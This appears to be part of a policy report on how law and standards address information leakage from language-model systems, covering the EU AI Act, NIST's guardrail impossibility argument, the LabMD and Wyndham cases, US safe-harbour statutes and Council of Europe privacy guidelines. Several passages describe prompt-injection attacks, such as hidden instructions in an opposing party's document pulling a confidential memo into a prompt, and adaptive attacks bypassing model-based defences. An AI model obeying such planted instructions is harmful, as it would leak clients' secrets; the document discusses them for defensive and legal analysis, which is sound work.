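The EU's AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to their risk, gives some voluntary standards a legal effect. The European Commission asks standards bodies to write a standard to support the Act. If it accepts the result, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's *Official Journal*. A provider whose high-risk system meets the standard then benefits from a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities presume the system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The provider may choose another way to comply, but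 it must then justify its choice without that help. An authority can also try to show that a system falls short despite meeting the standard. (Some US states use safe-harbour laws for a similar purpose.)

In October 2026, the Commission published its first reference to a standard under the Act, EN 18286. It covers quality management systems, which are the policies and procedures a provider uses to organise its compliance. Following the standard can help show that a provider has a testing procedure, but it creates no presumption that the system prevents information leakage.

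The cybersecurity part of Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist threats including data poisoning and attacks on confidentiality. The standard intended to support it, prEN 18282, is still a draft. EN 304 223 is a European standard, and ETSI notes that its "Developers" can be "providers" under the Act, but it cannot take the draft's place for now because it lacks the reference in the *Official Journal* that would create the presumption of conformity. Firms can consult guides such as the *Conformity assessment guideline*, which Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA, wrote while the harmonised standards were pending, but the guide is not legally binding.

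Even a finished prEN 18282 would help the law firm little. The firm's document assistant is probably not a high-risk system, because the Act's list covers AI that helps courts research and apply the law, not AI that helps private lawyers. The firm could still adopt the standard, but the statutory presumption would not apply. For systems the Act does cover, Jacobs, Kuch and Deu question in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* whether several of the assessment procedures suit AI, since the Act relies partly on procedures from other product laws.

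### What NIST's proof shows

On 9 June 2026, NIST announced a mathematical proof that no finite set of guardrails can protect an AI system against every hostile prompt. Guardrails are the filters, rules and other controls that keep a system within its operator's policy. If the proof is as general as NIST suggests, no one could truthfully certify that a system resists all prompt attacks.

Vassilev (2025) gives the proof in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, adapting a version of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Gödel showed in 1931 that a fixed set of mathematical rules cannot prove every true statement. Vassilev first considers an ideal system that accepts prompts of any length. The policy forbids infinitely many prompts, because anyone can lengthen a forbidden prompt by adding a harmless sentence.

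The next step uses the claim "every computer program that outputs this prompt is longer than n bits", where n is any fixed number. Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt, so the claim is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.

Suppose a checker could verify a proof of this claim for one of them. Someone could then write a program that goes through every forbidden prompt and every possible proof until the checker accepts a proof, then outputs the prompt it is about. Only the value of n changes in this program, and writing it takes about log₂ n bits. If the fixed part takes 10,000 bits and n is 1 million, the whole program is about 10,020 bits long. But it would output a prompt that, according to the verified claim, no program of 1 million bits or fewer can output. Because of this contradiction, the checker can never verify such a claim when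 n is large, even though infinitely many of these claims are true.

This proves a limit on verifying claims about the length of programs. Vassilev concludes that some hostile prompts will evade any policy, but that needs a further argument. A filter can block a prompt without proving anything about the shortest program that outputs it. For example, a filter that blocked every prompt would be useless, but no attack would get past it. The proof also has the program go through the forbidden prompts one by one, which assumes some way of identifying them. If a filter could identify them too, it could block them.

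Real models limit the length of prompts, so Vassilev gives a second version for a finite set of prompts. A complete list of forbidden prompts then exists in principle, and a filter that held the list would stop them all. He correctly argues that there are far too many possible prompts for anyone to test them all, but this is a practical limit rather than a logical one. Neither version gives the probability that an attack will succeed or a method for finding one.

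Experience gives better support for the practical conclusion. EchoLeak and the Grok attack both got past existing safeguards. Zhou and colleagues report that outsiders, by adapting their attacks, have bypassed most defences that rely on a model to tell instructions from data or harmful requests from harmless ones. Vassilev also argues informally that people can disguise a request in so many ways in human language that any fixed set of rules will probably miss some, and this argument is more convincing than the theorem.

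### What this means for a one-off certificate

NIST recommends that organisations keep searching for new attacks, update their guardrails when they find one, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly. The aim is to make an attack require more resources than attackers have. A certificate based on a single week of tests does not fit this approach, because it covers only one version of the system and the attacks the testers thought of that week.

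A certificate could still be useful if it stated the version tested, the attacks tried and an expiry date, and lapsed after a major change to the system. The British code only recommends that developers treat a major update as a new version and test it again. ETSI has published a specification for more frequent checks, *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026). According to CADE's *The European Telecommunications Standards Institute publishes specification on continuous conformity assessment*, the specification is meant to support compliance with the AI Act, particularly for systems that change over time.

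A leakage standard should require far more frequent testing for filters that have to recognise hostile language than for access controls that keep documents out of prompts. If the search software keeps the memo out of a prompt, no wording can make the model copy it from that prompt. Vassilev includes access controls among guardrails, but his theorem does not show that a user can obtain a document the software never supplies. An inspector could check these controls thoroughly once and then again whenever someone changes the software or the permissions.

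### Whether standards arrive too late

Standards bodies are often slow. Work on *ISO/IEC 27090* lasted from 2022 to October 2026. *AI security standard 27090*, a blog post from the same site as IsecT's commentary, notes that the work began in the year ChatGPT appeared. In those four years, firms went from trying out chatbots to connecting agents to their email and files. NIST's overlays are also late. The first drafts were originally due in early fiscal 2026, which began in October 2025.

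The British process was faster. The government opened its consultation in May 2024, published the code in January 2025 and had a European standard by December, less than 19 months in all. The drafters probably saved time by starting from existing guidance and keeping most of the provisions general. General provisions also stay relevant longer. The rule that a system should have only the permissions it needs applies to an agent that sends email as well as to a chatbot that reads one folder. However, general provisions are harder to test because they give a tester little to measure.

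A leakage standard could put its requirements and its tests in separate documents, as ETSI did for consumer devices. The main text would contain requirements that change slowly, such as checking permissions before retrieval and recording what the assistant opened. The test specification would list the channels, attacks and scoring methods, and its editors could revise it every few months. Customers would need to know which edition a firm had tested against, because a clean result against last year's attacks may be little evidence that a system resists current ones.

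Delays in finishing a standard also matter less in negligence law than under the AI Act. Under *The T.J. Hooper*, a court need not excuse a firm for waiting until a standards committee finishes. A provider's duty under the AI Act can apply before the standard is ready, and the provider must then work out for itself what Article 15 requires.

### Whether language models can meet security norms at all

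*Large Language Models as a (Bad) Security Norm* (2025) raises a more fundamental objection. Language models cannot satisfy established security norms, it argues, because they answer irregularly and nobody can fully inspect or control them. Those norms include following best practice and always striving to understand the whole system. On this view, systems based on such models also fail the AI Act and two EU cybersecurity laws, the Cyber Resilience Act (digital products) and NIS2 (organisations in important sectors), and a standard that certified them would make poor security look acceptable.

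The objection is strong when the model itself is the safeguard. If only an instruction to the model keeps the $4 million figure from another client, nobody can show that the instruction will always work. The published evidence for many defences is also thin. Of 20 defences that Zhou and colleagues classed as protecting a model's behaviour, only five had been fully tested against attackers who adapted to them, and eight had not been tested this way at all. Researchers had tried only 15 of the survey's 50 defences on a commercial service.

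But a standard can apply to the whole system, and most of the system is ordinary software. A permission check, for example, gives the same answer every time, and an engineer can inspect it. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity, and negligence law requires reasonable care. Neither demands that a system never fail, so the claim that language models cannot comply with the law goes too far. Provision 3.4 of the British code acknowledges that AI systems will keep a higher level of risk even after the operator has applied its controls.

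Permission checks can all be correct and still let an attack reach a secret. The manufacturer's own lawyer may properly ask the assistant to compare the settlement memo with a document from the other side. If that document contains hidden instructions, the secret and the attack are in the same prompt. The firm would then need a person to approve outgoing searches and emails, as suggested for EchoLeak. Zhou and colleagues note that such defences make a system less flexible, but their protection does not depend on how the model behaves. A firm that finds approval too inconvenient could keep its most sensitive files out of the assistant.

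## The LabMD ruling and the state laws that reward a recognised security standard

Most US data-security laws require "reasonable" protection rather than compliance with a named standard such as EN 304 223 or ISO/IEC 27090. Regulators and courts have to decide what that means for each firm. In 2018, a federal appeals court threw out an order against LabMD that relied on the same word, because the order didn't make clear what the company had to do to comply. Several states have since given legal advantages to firms that follow a published security framework.

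### A patient file on a music-sharing network

LabMD was a medical laboratory that tested samples for cancer. In 2005 someone, probably the billing manager, installed the file-sharing program LimeWire on the manager's work computer, against company policy. People used LimeWire to swap music and videos over a network that had two to five million users logged in at any time. The manager had set the whole "My Documents" folder to be shared. Between July 2007 and May 2008, the folder contained a 1,718-page file on 9,300 people, with their names, dates of birth, Social Security numbers and laboratory test codes. A modern equivalent would be an employee connecting an unapproved AI assistant to a folder of client files.

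Tiversa, a data-security company, downloaded the file in February 2008 and then offered to sell LabMD its services. It falsely claimed that other people were searching for the file and downloading copies. LabMD removed LimeWire but refused to buy anything. In 2009, Tiversa arranged for the file to reach the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that enforces a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices.

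The FTC's 2013 complaint covered much more than LimeWire. It listed seven general failings, including weak staff training and outdated operating systems, and alleged that "taken together" they amounted to unreasonable security. An administrative judge dismissed the case because the FTC had not proved that the failings caused, or were likely to cause, substantial injury. In 2016 the FTC's commissioners overruled the judge and ordered LabMD, which had stopped operating but still held patients' data, to set up a security programme "reasonably designed" to protect personal information. An outside professional would have to assess the programme every two years for twenty years.

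### Why the court would not enforce the order

Judge Tjoflat (2018) wrote the Eleventh Circuit's opinion in *LabMD, Inc. v. Fed. Trade Comm'n*, LabMD's appeal against an FTC order. The court assumed for the sake of argument that LabMD's poor security was an unfair practice, and it identified negligence law as the apparent source of the FTC's standard. It then had to decide whether the order was enforceable. Disobeying the order could cost LabMD up to $41,484 for each violation, or for each day a violation continued, so the company had to be able to tell what the order required.

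Tjoflat imagined the FTC later accusing LabMD of leaving out some measure, x. LabMD's expert testifies that a reasonably designed programme does not need x, and the FTC's equally qualified expert testifies that it does. The order doesn't mention x, and the judge has no way to choose between the experts based on it. Because the FTC must prove a violation by clear and convincing evidence, it loses. If the judge ordered LabMD to adopt x anyway, he would be rewriting the order, and the FTC could return to ask for y and then z. Eventually the judge would be managing the company's security on the FTC's behalf.

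The court therefore vacated the order. It suggested that the FTC could have ordered LabMD to prevent employees from installing unauthorised programs if the complaint had been only about LimeWire. A tester could check compliance with that order by trying to install an unauthorised program.

The court did not find that LabMD's security was good enough or decide that a firm can be liable only for breaking a specific written rule. Another appeals court had already rejected the latter position.

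### What Wyndham should have known

Hackers broke into the computer systems of Wyndham, a hotel company, three times in 2008 and 2009. According to the FTC, they took payment-card information from more than 619,000 people, which led to at least $10.6 million in fraud. The FTC alleged that Wyndham let its hotels store card details in readable text, that at least one hotel's system used "micros" as both username and password, and that Wyndham had no firewall at critical points in its network. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Wyndham Worldwide Corporation* (2015), the Third Circuit took these allegations as true, as a court must when a defendant asks it to dismiss a case before trial.

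Wyndham argued that nobody had told it which security practices the law required. The Third Circuit replied that the statute calls for a cost-benefit analysis, which weighs the probability and size of the harm to consumers against the cost of stronger security. These are essentially the quantities in Hand's formula. The court said a company is "not entitled to such precision as would eliminate all close calls" and has fair notice if it can reasonably foresee that a court could find its conduct unlawful. That possibility should have been "painfully clear" to Wyndham after the second break-in, the court said. Wyndham settled with the FTC that December, according to EPIC, a privacy group that had supported the agency in the case.

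The two rulings are compatible. *Wyndham* concerned whether a general standard can make a firm liable for its past conduct, while *LabMD* concerned what a regulator can order a firm to do in the future under threat of daily penalties. After a leak, a court could decide that any reasonable firm would have checked permissions before its assistant retrieved a file. But an order that tells the firm only to be reasonable may be unenforceable.

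*Wyndham* also shows how a non-binding document can matter in court. In 2007, the FTC published a guidebook recommending that companies use firewalls and strong passwords and consider encryption. The guidebook did not state that the law required any of these, but the Third Circuit held that it could have helped Wyndham realise its practices might be unlawful, as could the FTC's earlier complaints against other companies. A published leakage standard could warn companies in the same way, although a court might give it less weight if it came from a private body instead of the agency that enforces the law.

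### More specific orders after 2018

The law firm Debevoise's *LabMD Beats FTC in Cybersecurity Appeal* (2018) pointed out that most of the FTC's existing data-security settlements contained similar wording, so the ruling cast doubt on whether the agency could enforce them. The FTC changed its approach in 2019. In a January 2020 blog post, it described seven new orders, including ones against the credit bureau Equifax and the router maker D-Link. Each still required a comprehensive security programme, but added specific safeguards against the problems alleged in the complaint, such as yearly staff training, access controls, encryption and a system for installing security updates.

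The new orders also made it easier to check compliance. Outside assessors must identify the evidence for their conclusions, including interviews, documents and samples they chose themselves. The FTC can reject an assessor who does poor work, and a senior company officer must certify compliance every year.

Some defence lawyers were unimpressed, including Doug Meal, who had represented Wyndham. He and his colleagues responded to the post two months later in *FTC Data Security Consent Orders Are New But Not Improved* (Meal, Visser and colleagues, 2020). They had some reason for scepticism, because the orders kept the general duty, and the FTC might still struggle to enforce that duty alone. But the FTC could enforce a requirement to encrypt certain data without asking a judge to decide what a reasonable programme contains.

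*LabMD* does not apply directly to a voluntary standard, which carries no penalties. But if a regulator's order or a contract requires a firm to follow the standard, two experts could end up disagreeing about what it means. Its requirements therefore need to be clear enough for a judge to tell which expert is right. For a document assistant, they might look like this:

| Vague requirement | Requirement that a judge could apply |
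|---|---|
| Keep clients' information reasonably separate | Before a passage enters a prompt, software confirms that the user may open the file it came from |
| Monitor the assistant appropriately | Record which files the assistant opened, when and for whom, and keep the record for one year |
| Test the system regularly | After each change of model or permissions, ask 3,000 questions designed to draw out canaries from other clients' files, and report every canary that appears |
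| Manage suppliers responsibly | Keep a current list of every company that receives prompts |

A firm could meet all four specific requirements and still leak information by a route they don't list. The standard should therefore include a general duty to look for other risks, as the FTC's newer orders do. A court could consider that duty in a negligence case, where judges are used to deciding close cases. Auditors and regulators could rely mainly on the specific requirements.

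### Where US law already asks for reasonable protection

The same vague word appears in many other places. Cronin (2025), in *Cybersecurity Safe Harbor?*, observes that reasonableness is the standard of care in nearly every state and in every federal agency with cybersecurity regulations. What it requires has "long vexed both businesses and policymakers", in the words of Shackelford et al., who studied the question in a law review article. By June 2024 the FTC had brought 47 cases over unfair or deceptive security practices, according to Messieh (2024), in *"Reasonable" cybersecurity in forty-seven cases*. These are the main duties that could apply to a language-model system:

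| Area of law | Who has the duty | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair practices (FTC Act, section 5) | Most businesses | No unfair practices, which the FTC takes to include unreasonable security |
| Health (HIPAA Security Rule) | Health providers, insurers and contractors that handle patient data for them | "Reasonable and appropriate" safeguards for electronic patient data |
| Finance (Gramm-Leach-Bliley Safeguards Rule) | Lenders, tax preparers and other non-bank financial firms | A programme suited to the firm's size and the sensitivity of its data, plus specific measures such as encryption |
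| Trade secrets (Defend Trade Secrets Act) | The owner of the secret | "Reasonable measures" to keep it secret |
| Lawyers' professional duties (American Bar Association Model Rule 1.6(c), where a state has adopted it) | Lawyers | "Reasonable efforts" to prevent unauthorised disclosure of client information |

The lawyers' duty matters most for the law firm's settlement memo, because the FTC's cases are about harm to consumers and the memo belongs to a manufacturer. The official comment on the lawyers' rule lists factors to consider, including how sensitive the information is, how likely it is to get out without further safeguards, and what those safeguards would cost. These are close to Hand's three terms. Another factor in the comment, which Hand did not mention, is whether a safeguard would make it too hard for lawyers to represent their clients.

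The trade-secret duty differs because the owner must protect its own information. Suppose the manufacturer's engineers paste a secret formula into an unapproved chatbot, and a competitor later obtains it. If a court finds that the manufacturer took no reasonable measures to protect the formula, the manufacturer can't use trade-secret law against the competitor. A company might therefore want to follow a leakage standard even if nobody could sue it for a leak.

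### How the safe-harbour laws work

A safe-harbour law limits the liability of a firm that followed a recognised security standard before a data breach. Ohio's safe-harbour law, chapter 1354 of the Ohio Revised Code (*Businesses Maintaining Recognized Cybersecurity Programs*), took effect in November 2018. It gives such firms an affirmative defence, which the defendant has to raise and prove, and which defeats the claim even if the plaintiff's allegations are true.

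To use the defence, a firm must have a written security programme and comply with it. The programme must "reasonably conform" to the current version of a framework on the state's list. The list includes NIST's cybersecurity framework, its SP 800-53 catalogue, the Center for Internet Security's controls and the ISO/IEC 27000 family of standards. Firms in regulated industries can use certain federal rules instead, such as the security rule for health data. The programme must also suit the firm's size, activities and resources, the sensitivity of its information, and the cost of security tools. When a framework changes, the firm has a year to conform to the new version.

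The defence covers only tort claims, such as negligence. It does not cover claims under a contract or another statute, or actions by the FTC, although KMK Law's *Ohio's Data Protection Act* notes that the firm's security work could still help it in those cases. The law defines a data breach as unauthorised access to and acquisition of information about individuals that creates a material risk of identity theft or other fraud. The settlement memo therefore falls outside the law, and a law firm that the manufacturer sued for negligence would have no statutory defence. The definition also excludes information that an employee acquires in good faith for the firm's purposes, as long as it is not disclosed further. If an assistant shows one client's medical records to a lawyer working for another client, this may not count as a data breach.

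Other states have changed both what a firm must do and what it gets in return. Crowell & Moring's *Reducing Your Exposure* (2026), a law firm's survey, describes these variants:

| State and start date | What the firm must do | What it gains |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio, November 2018 | Follow a written programme based on a listed framework | A defence to tort claims |
| Utah, May 2021 | Much the same as in Ohio | A defence to any claim under Utah law that its security was inadequate, and sometimes to claims about its response |
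| Connecticut, October 2021 | Much the same as in Ohio | No punitive damages in tort cases, except for gross negligence or wilful misconduct |
| Iowa, July 2023 | Much the same as in Ohio | A defence to tort claims |
| Tennessee, May 2024 | Avoid gross negligence and wilful misconduct | Protection from class actions |
| Texas, September 2025 | Have fewer than 250 employees and run a programme suited to its size | No exemplary damages |
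| Oklahoma, January 2026 | Use "reasonable safeguards" and notify people of breaches | No civil penalties, and a defence to civil actions under the state's breach law |

Some smaller differences between the state laws matter for leakage. In Utah, a firm can lose the defence if it had actual notice of a threat, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel. That could matter to a developer that leaves a reported flaw open for months, as Grok's developer did. Connecticut gives firms only six months to adapt to a revised framework, according to another law firm, Troutman Pepper (2021). Iowa requires firms to make a yearly calculation of the probable loss from a breach, according to Mondaq's *Incident Response Defenses*. This would give a court a starting point for P × L, although it would be the firm's own estimate.

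Oklahoma's law does little to make the outcome predictable, because its test is whether the firm used reasonable safeguards, which the parties would have argued about anyway. Tennessee's protection from class actions does not depend on a security programme, so a firm can benefit without following NIST guidance. Nebraska adopted a similar protection in 2025. West Virginia's governor, however, vetoed a safe harbour in 2024 (Troutman Pepper, 2024).

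### The Texas law

Texas Governor Greg Abbott signed the state's safe-harbour bill in June 2025. By then, plaintiffs' lawyers were also suing smaller organisations after breaches, according to Workplace Privacy Report's *Texas Enacts Liability Shield from Punitive Damages for Certain Small Businesses* (2025). The law, chapter 542 of the Texas Business and Commerce Code, *Cybersecurity Program* (2025), applies to businesses in Texas that have fewer than 250 employees and own or license computerised data that includes sensitive personal information.

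The programme must have administrative, technical and physical safeguards. The other requirements depend on the number of employees:

| Employees | What the programme must meet |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 | "Simplified requirements", including password policies and staff training |
| 20 to 99 | "Moderate requirements", including the most basic group of the Center for Internet Security's controls |
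| 100 to 249 | The requirements of a recognised framework |

Texas accepts all the general frameworks on Ohio's list. It adds three more, including SOC 2 (a common audit for companies that handle customers' data), as well as "other similar frameworks or standards of the cybersecurity industry". Businesses subject to certain federal rules must also meet those rules, and businesses that take card payments may have to follow the card industry's standard. When a general framework changes, a business has at least a year to update its programme.

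Read literally, the law requires every programme both to conform to a recognised framework and to meet the requirements for the business's size. A firm with ten employees would then need a full framework as well as its password policy and training, which would make the lighter tier for small firms pointless. The legislature presumably meant the lighter requirements to be enough, but a plaintiff could argue otherwise.

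In return, the business is protected only from exemplary damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating the victim. Suppose a Texas law firm with 60 employees leaks the medical records of injured clients, and a jury awards them $200,000 for their losses and $400,000 in exemplary damages. If the firm proves it had a qualifying programme at the time of the breach, it avoids the $400,000 but still owes the $200,000. The benefit may be smaller than this example suggests, because Texas generally allows exemplary damages only for fraud, malice or gross negligence, and a firm with a working security programme is less likely to have been grossly negligent.

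In *Texas Provides Small Businesses with Limited Immunity for Some Data Breaches*, the law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon, writing from the defendants' side, calls the Texas law the weakest of the state laws. It argues that exemplary damages are rarely an issue in breach cases and that small businesses are less likely to be sued.

### Whether any safe harbour names an AI security standard

Neither Ohio's list nor Texas's names a standard for AI security, and Crowell & Moring's survey does not mention one in any other state. A firm could still argue that one qualifies. ISO/IEC 27090 is numbered in the 27000 series, which Texas accepts, but a programme can hardly conform to guidance that sets no requirements. EN 304 223 does set requirements, and a Texas firm could argue that it falls under the state's open category of "similar" standards, which Ohio's list lacks.

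NIST's planned AI overlays have a better chance because they adapt SP 800-53, which both states list, so a firm that used an overlay would still be following a listed framework. However, neither law would require a firm to use one. It could base its programme on the general SP 800-53 catalogue and still claim protection after its assistant leaked information.

As enacted in 2025, Texas's separate AI law, the Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, offers a defence to a firm that discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's risk-management profile for generative AI or another recognised framework for managing AI risk. But the defence applies only to violations of that Act, which the state attorney general enforces. The Act prohibits practices such as building AI to encourage self-harm or to discriminate unlawfully, and it has no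 general rule against information leakage. Chapter 542 covers data breaches but names no AI guidance, so neither law gives a firm a clear reason to test its document assistant for leaks.

### The arguments for and against safe harbours

Supporters of safe harbours argue that even a careful firm can suffer a breach and that the law should take its efforts into account. A working group of the Conference of Western Attorneys General (CWAG, 2021) proposed that states consider a safe harbour for businesses that take reasonable steps, but conceded that unanimity was not possible. Safe harbours also give firms a reason to spend money on security before a breach, and a list of frameworks to choose from. According to Quinn Emanuel, Ohio's legislative staff expected the state's law to discourage some lawsuits and help courts resolve others faster.

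It is not clear that these laws have led firms to improve their security. When Ohio passed its law, Chartable's *Promoting Better Cybersecurity*, a podcast listing, raised the questions of whether the named standards were protective enough and whether the defence would persuade firms to improve. Eight years later, there is still little public evidence on either. The Center for Internet Security's *Texas Becomes Fifth Safe Harbor State* (2025) welcomed the Texas law as an incentive to adopt strong programmes, but the Center has an interest in the law, which names its controls.

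One objection to safe harbours is that they can treat a minimum as sufficient. In *The T.J. Hooper*, Hand held that a court may find a whole trade's precautions inadequate. Ohio's defence removes much of that power in the cases it covers. Suppose a firm follows a listed framework but never checks the messages between its AI agents. El Yagoubi and colleagues found leaks in such messages in more than two-thirds of runs. If checking them would have been cheap, the firm could be liable under Hand's formula for not doing so. In Ohio, it could argue that the framework did not specifically call for the check. European presumptions of conformity carry a similar risk, but authorities can rebut them.

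Victims also lose a way to recover their losses. If each of the 9,300 people in LabMD's file had lost $100, hardly any would have sued alone, but together their claim would have been $930,000. Tennessee and Nebraska would generally block that class action unless the firm had been at least grossly negligent, and they would not require a security programme in return. California's Consumer Privacy Act, by contrast, lets people sue a business over certain data breaches that result from a lack of reasonable security. The objection would be stronger against a federal limit on liability. EPIC's *Now is Not the Time to Limit Cyber Liability and State Enforcement* opposes a Senate proposal that would protect major technology firms and restrict state enforcement.

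The meaning of "conform" is also open to dispute. Shook, Hardy & Bacon expect plaintiffs to argue that a programme conforms to a framework only if it meets every part of it. Ohio's "reasonably conforms" is more forgiving, but "reasonably" is the word that caused the trouble in *LabMD*. Two experts could disagree about whether a programme with one missing control reasonably conforms, although they would at least have the text of a framework to argue over. An unclear order would have helped LabMD, because the FTC had to prove that the company had disobeyed it, but a firm that claims a safe harbour has to prove that it complied, so unclear requirements could deprive it of the defence.

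No widely reported court decision appears to have applied any of these defences. Judges may have had few chances to do so, because whether a programme conformed is a question of fact that they often can't resolve early in a case, and many breach cases settle before they reach it. Plaintiffs can also avoid some of the defences by suing for breach of contract.

A state that wanted to cover language-model systems could protect only firms that had used the method in a recognised leakage standard to test the boundary that failed. For example, a firm that had tested the separation between its clients' files in this way would have some protection if that separation later failed, but none if the information escaped through a supplier's logs that it had never examined. If the protection applied only to punitive damages, as in Connecticut and Texas, victims could still recover their losses.

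## The Council of Europe's draft guidelines and what privacy law asks beyond security

The safe-harbour laws reward firms for protecting information well. Privacy statutes also limit which personal data a firm may hold and how it may use that data, so a language-model system can pass every leakage test and still break the law. The Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, applies these limits to language-model systems in its *Draft Guidelines on Privacy and Data Protection* (2026).

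### The guidelines' legal force

The guidelines interpret Convention 108, a 1981 treaty that requires member countries to protect personal data in their national laws. A 2018 protocol updates the treaty, and the updated text is known as Convention 108+. The protocol needs 38 ratifications to enter into force. It had 34 in June 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *Abridged Report* (2026) on a meeting of the treaty's committee.

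The guidelines are therefore advice about a treaty that is not yet in force, and nobody could sue a firm merely for ignoring them. A later draft, quoted in PPC Land's *Council of Europe drafts privacy rules for AI chatbots and agents* (2026), states that the guidelines "neither create new rights nor impose obligations additional to" those in the treaty. The guidelines could still influence regulators, because staff of national data-protection authorities sit on the committee, and the authorities in EU countries already enforce similar principles under the GDPR.

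As far as the public record shows, the committee has not adopted the guidelines. In June it discussed the third revision, dated 12 May 2026, and asked for comments. A fourth revision followed on 26 August. PPC Land reported that adoption was possible at the November plenary, but the committee had not committed to a date.

### What developers and deployers would have to do

The third revision follows personal data through five stages: creating a model, adapting it after its initial training, building it into a system, running the system, and users' interaction with it. The fourth revision adds stages for major changes and for retiring the system. At every stage, a firm should identify, assess and reduce the risks to people, and monitor those that remain. It should assess the model and the surrounding system separately.

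An assessment does not make a project lawful. If a firm cannot reduce a risk enough, the Council of Europe expects it to redesign the system or abandon the use. The British code, by contrast, lets an operator consider its own tolerance for risk. The law firm Simmons & Simmons, in *Council of Europe draft LLM guidelines* (2026), reads the draft as "a structured warning" that many familiar design choices fit poorly with long-standing principles.

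Developers should build in privacy from the moment they collect training data, for example by filtering out personal details. Deployers who decide how a system uses personal data are responsible for that use, even if they bought the model from someone else.

The third revision's sections on each party's duties contained only headings, so most of the practical detail comes from the fourth. As PPC Land describes it, a firm that runs AI agents should:

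- keep an inventory of every model, tool, memory store and data flow;
- give each agent only the credentials its task needs, and separate permission to read data from permission to change or send it;
- test the complete system before launch and after significant changes, including against prompt injection;
- have a person with real authority review any action that could have serious or irreversible effects;
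- turn off persistent memory by default unless it serves a specified purpose;
- be able to find, correct and delete personal data in every layer of memory, including caches and search indexes.

The firm should also keep records that let it reconstruct what an agent did, and limit who can read them and for how long. It should not rely on a model's written reasoning as an audit record. These demands go further on logs than the British code does.

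### The study behind the guidelines

Much of the guidelines' analysis comes from *Privacy and Data Protection Risks in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Barberá and Popa-Fabre, 2025), a study the committee endorsed in June 2025. Barberá and Popa-Fabre reviewed technical research and interviewed model developers, deployers, auditors, regulators and researchers about how they manage privacy risks. Most asked for anonymity, but six organisations agreed to be named, including the telecoms company KPN and the consultancy Capgemini.

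Several companies, large and small, treated data security as if it were the whole of data protection. Some organisations used real customer data in experiments without adequate safeguards. Few had a formal way to rank risks, and several started fixing problems without first estimating how likely or serious they were. Only a few made even partial use of techniques such as differential privacy. These findings come from interviews and do not establish how common each practice is across the industry.

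The study also describes a harm that no leakage test would detect. In August 2024, a German journalist who had reported on criminal trials found that Microsoft's Copilot described him as the perpetrator of the crimes. Barberá and Popa-Fabre explain that a model learns associations from words that appear near each other, and the journalist's name appeared in many articles about those crimes. Copilot's answer disclosed no secret, but it was false, and data-protection law requires personal data to be accurate.

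### Which demands a security standard can help to meet

A security standard can provide evidence of compliance with many of the treaty's requirements, but someone applying the law has to make the final decision on most of them.

| Article of Convention 108+ | Evidence a standard could supply | What the law has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| 5, legitimacy and data quality | Records of where data came from; memorisation tests | Whether there is a lawful basis, a legitimate purpose and a real need for the data |
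| 6, sensitive data | Tests of who can open health records | Whether the firm may use or infer such data at all |
| 7, security | Access-control tests, attack tests and logs | How much security the risk calls for |
| 8, transparency | A list of data stores and recipients | What people must be told |
| 9, rights | A search that finds every copy of a person's data | Who can demand access, correction or erasure, and when a firm may refuse |
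| 10, risk assessment and design | Test results after each change | Whether the remaining risk to people is acceptable |
| 14, transfers abroad | A list of countries that receive prompts | Whether protection there is adequate |

Suppose the law firm's settlement memo names an engineer who works for the other side, and the engineer asks the firm to erase that information. A standard can ensure that the firm is able to find the name in the memo, the search index, the assistant's memory and the logs, but it cannot determine whether the firm has to delete it. Under Article 17 of the GDPR, the firm could probably refuse while it needs the memo for a legal claim, although a forgotten copy in a log would be harder to justify. A standard also cannot create the engineer's remedies for a wrongful refusal, which are a complaint to the regulator or a lawsuit.

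A firm that wants to organise both kinds of work could use NIST's Privacy Framework, a voluntary tool for managing privacy risk. NIST published version 1.0 in January 2020 and a draft of version 1.1, with new material on AI, in April 2025. The framework treats security breaches as only one source of privacy risk, because ordinary, authorised use of data can also harm people. It helps a firm find such uses and decide who is responsible for them, but following it does not give the firm a lawful basis for processing personal data.

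### Articles 25 and 32 and the "state of the art"

The GDPR connects security standards to privacy law most directly in Articles 32 and 25. Article 32 requires controllers and processors to provide security appropriate to the risk. Its examples include encryption and a process for regularly testing whether security measures work. Article 25 requires controllers to design their systems around the data-protection principles and to ensure that by default they use only the personal data needed for each purpose. That limit covers how much data they collect, how long they keep it and who can see it.

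Under both articles, a firm must take account of the "state of the art", the cost of a measure, and the likelihood and severity of the risks to people. These are close to the terms of Hand's formula. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data-protection authorities, says in its guidance on Article 25 that the state of the art refers to technology available on the market and changes over time. It adds that recognised standards can help show what the state of the art is.

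The test is therefore what a firm could have bought or built, which may be better than what its competitors use, as the radios were in *The T.J. Hooper*. Differential privacy for large models is a harder case. Few of the organisations in Barberá and Popa-Fabre's study used it, which is not decisive, but how much it reduces a model's abilities is relevant.

EU privacy law places the burden of proof differently from American negligence law. In 2019 hackers stole data on millions of people from Bulgaria's tax agency, and some of those people sued. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2023 that the theft did not by itself prove that the agency's security was inadequate, but that the agency, as controller of the data, had to prove its security was appropriate. In an American negligence case, the claimant would usually have to prove that the security was inadequate. Dated test results that state the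 number of trials are therefore even more useful to a firm in Europe.

Following a standard does not guarantee compliance. The GDPR lets a firm use a code of conduct or certification as one element in showing that it complied, but only if it was approved through the regulation's own procedure. Publication by ETSI does not give EN 304 223 that status. The fines also suggest that security is only part of what the law protects. A firm that breaches Article 25 or 32 can be fined up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum is twice that for using data without a lawful basis or denying people their rights.

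### A provider that reuses conversations

Christakis (2026), in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, compared the policies, help pages and settings of the consumer chatbots ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Grok in February 2026. All five providers trained on consumers' conversations by default and reserved the right to have people read them. At least two could train on a whole conversation once the user clicked a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, even if the user had opted out of training. One kept conversations for 30 days if the user refused training and for five years if the user agreed, although users could delete them sooner.

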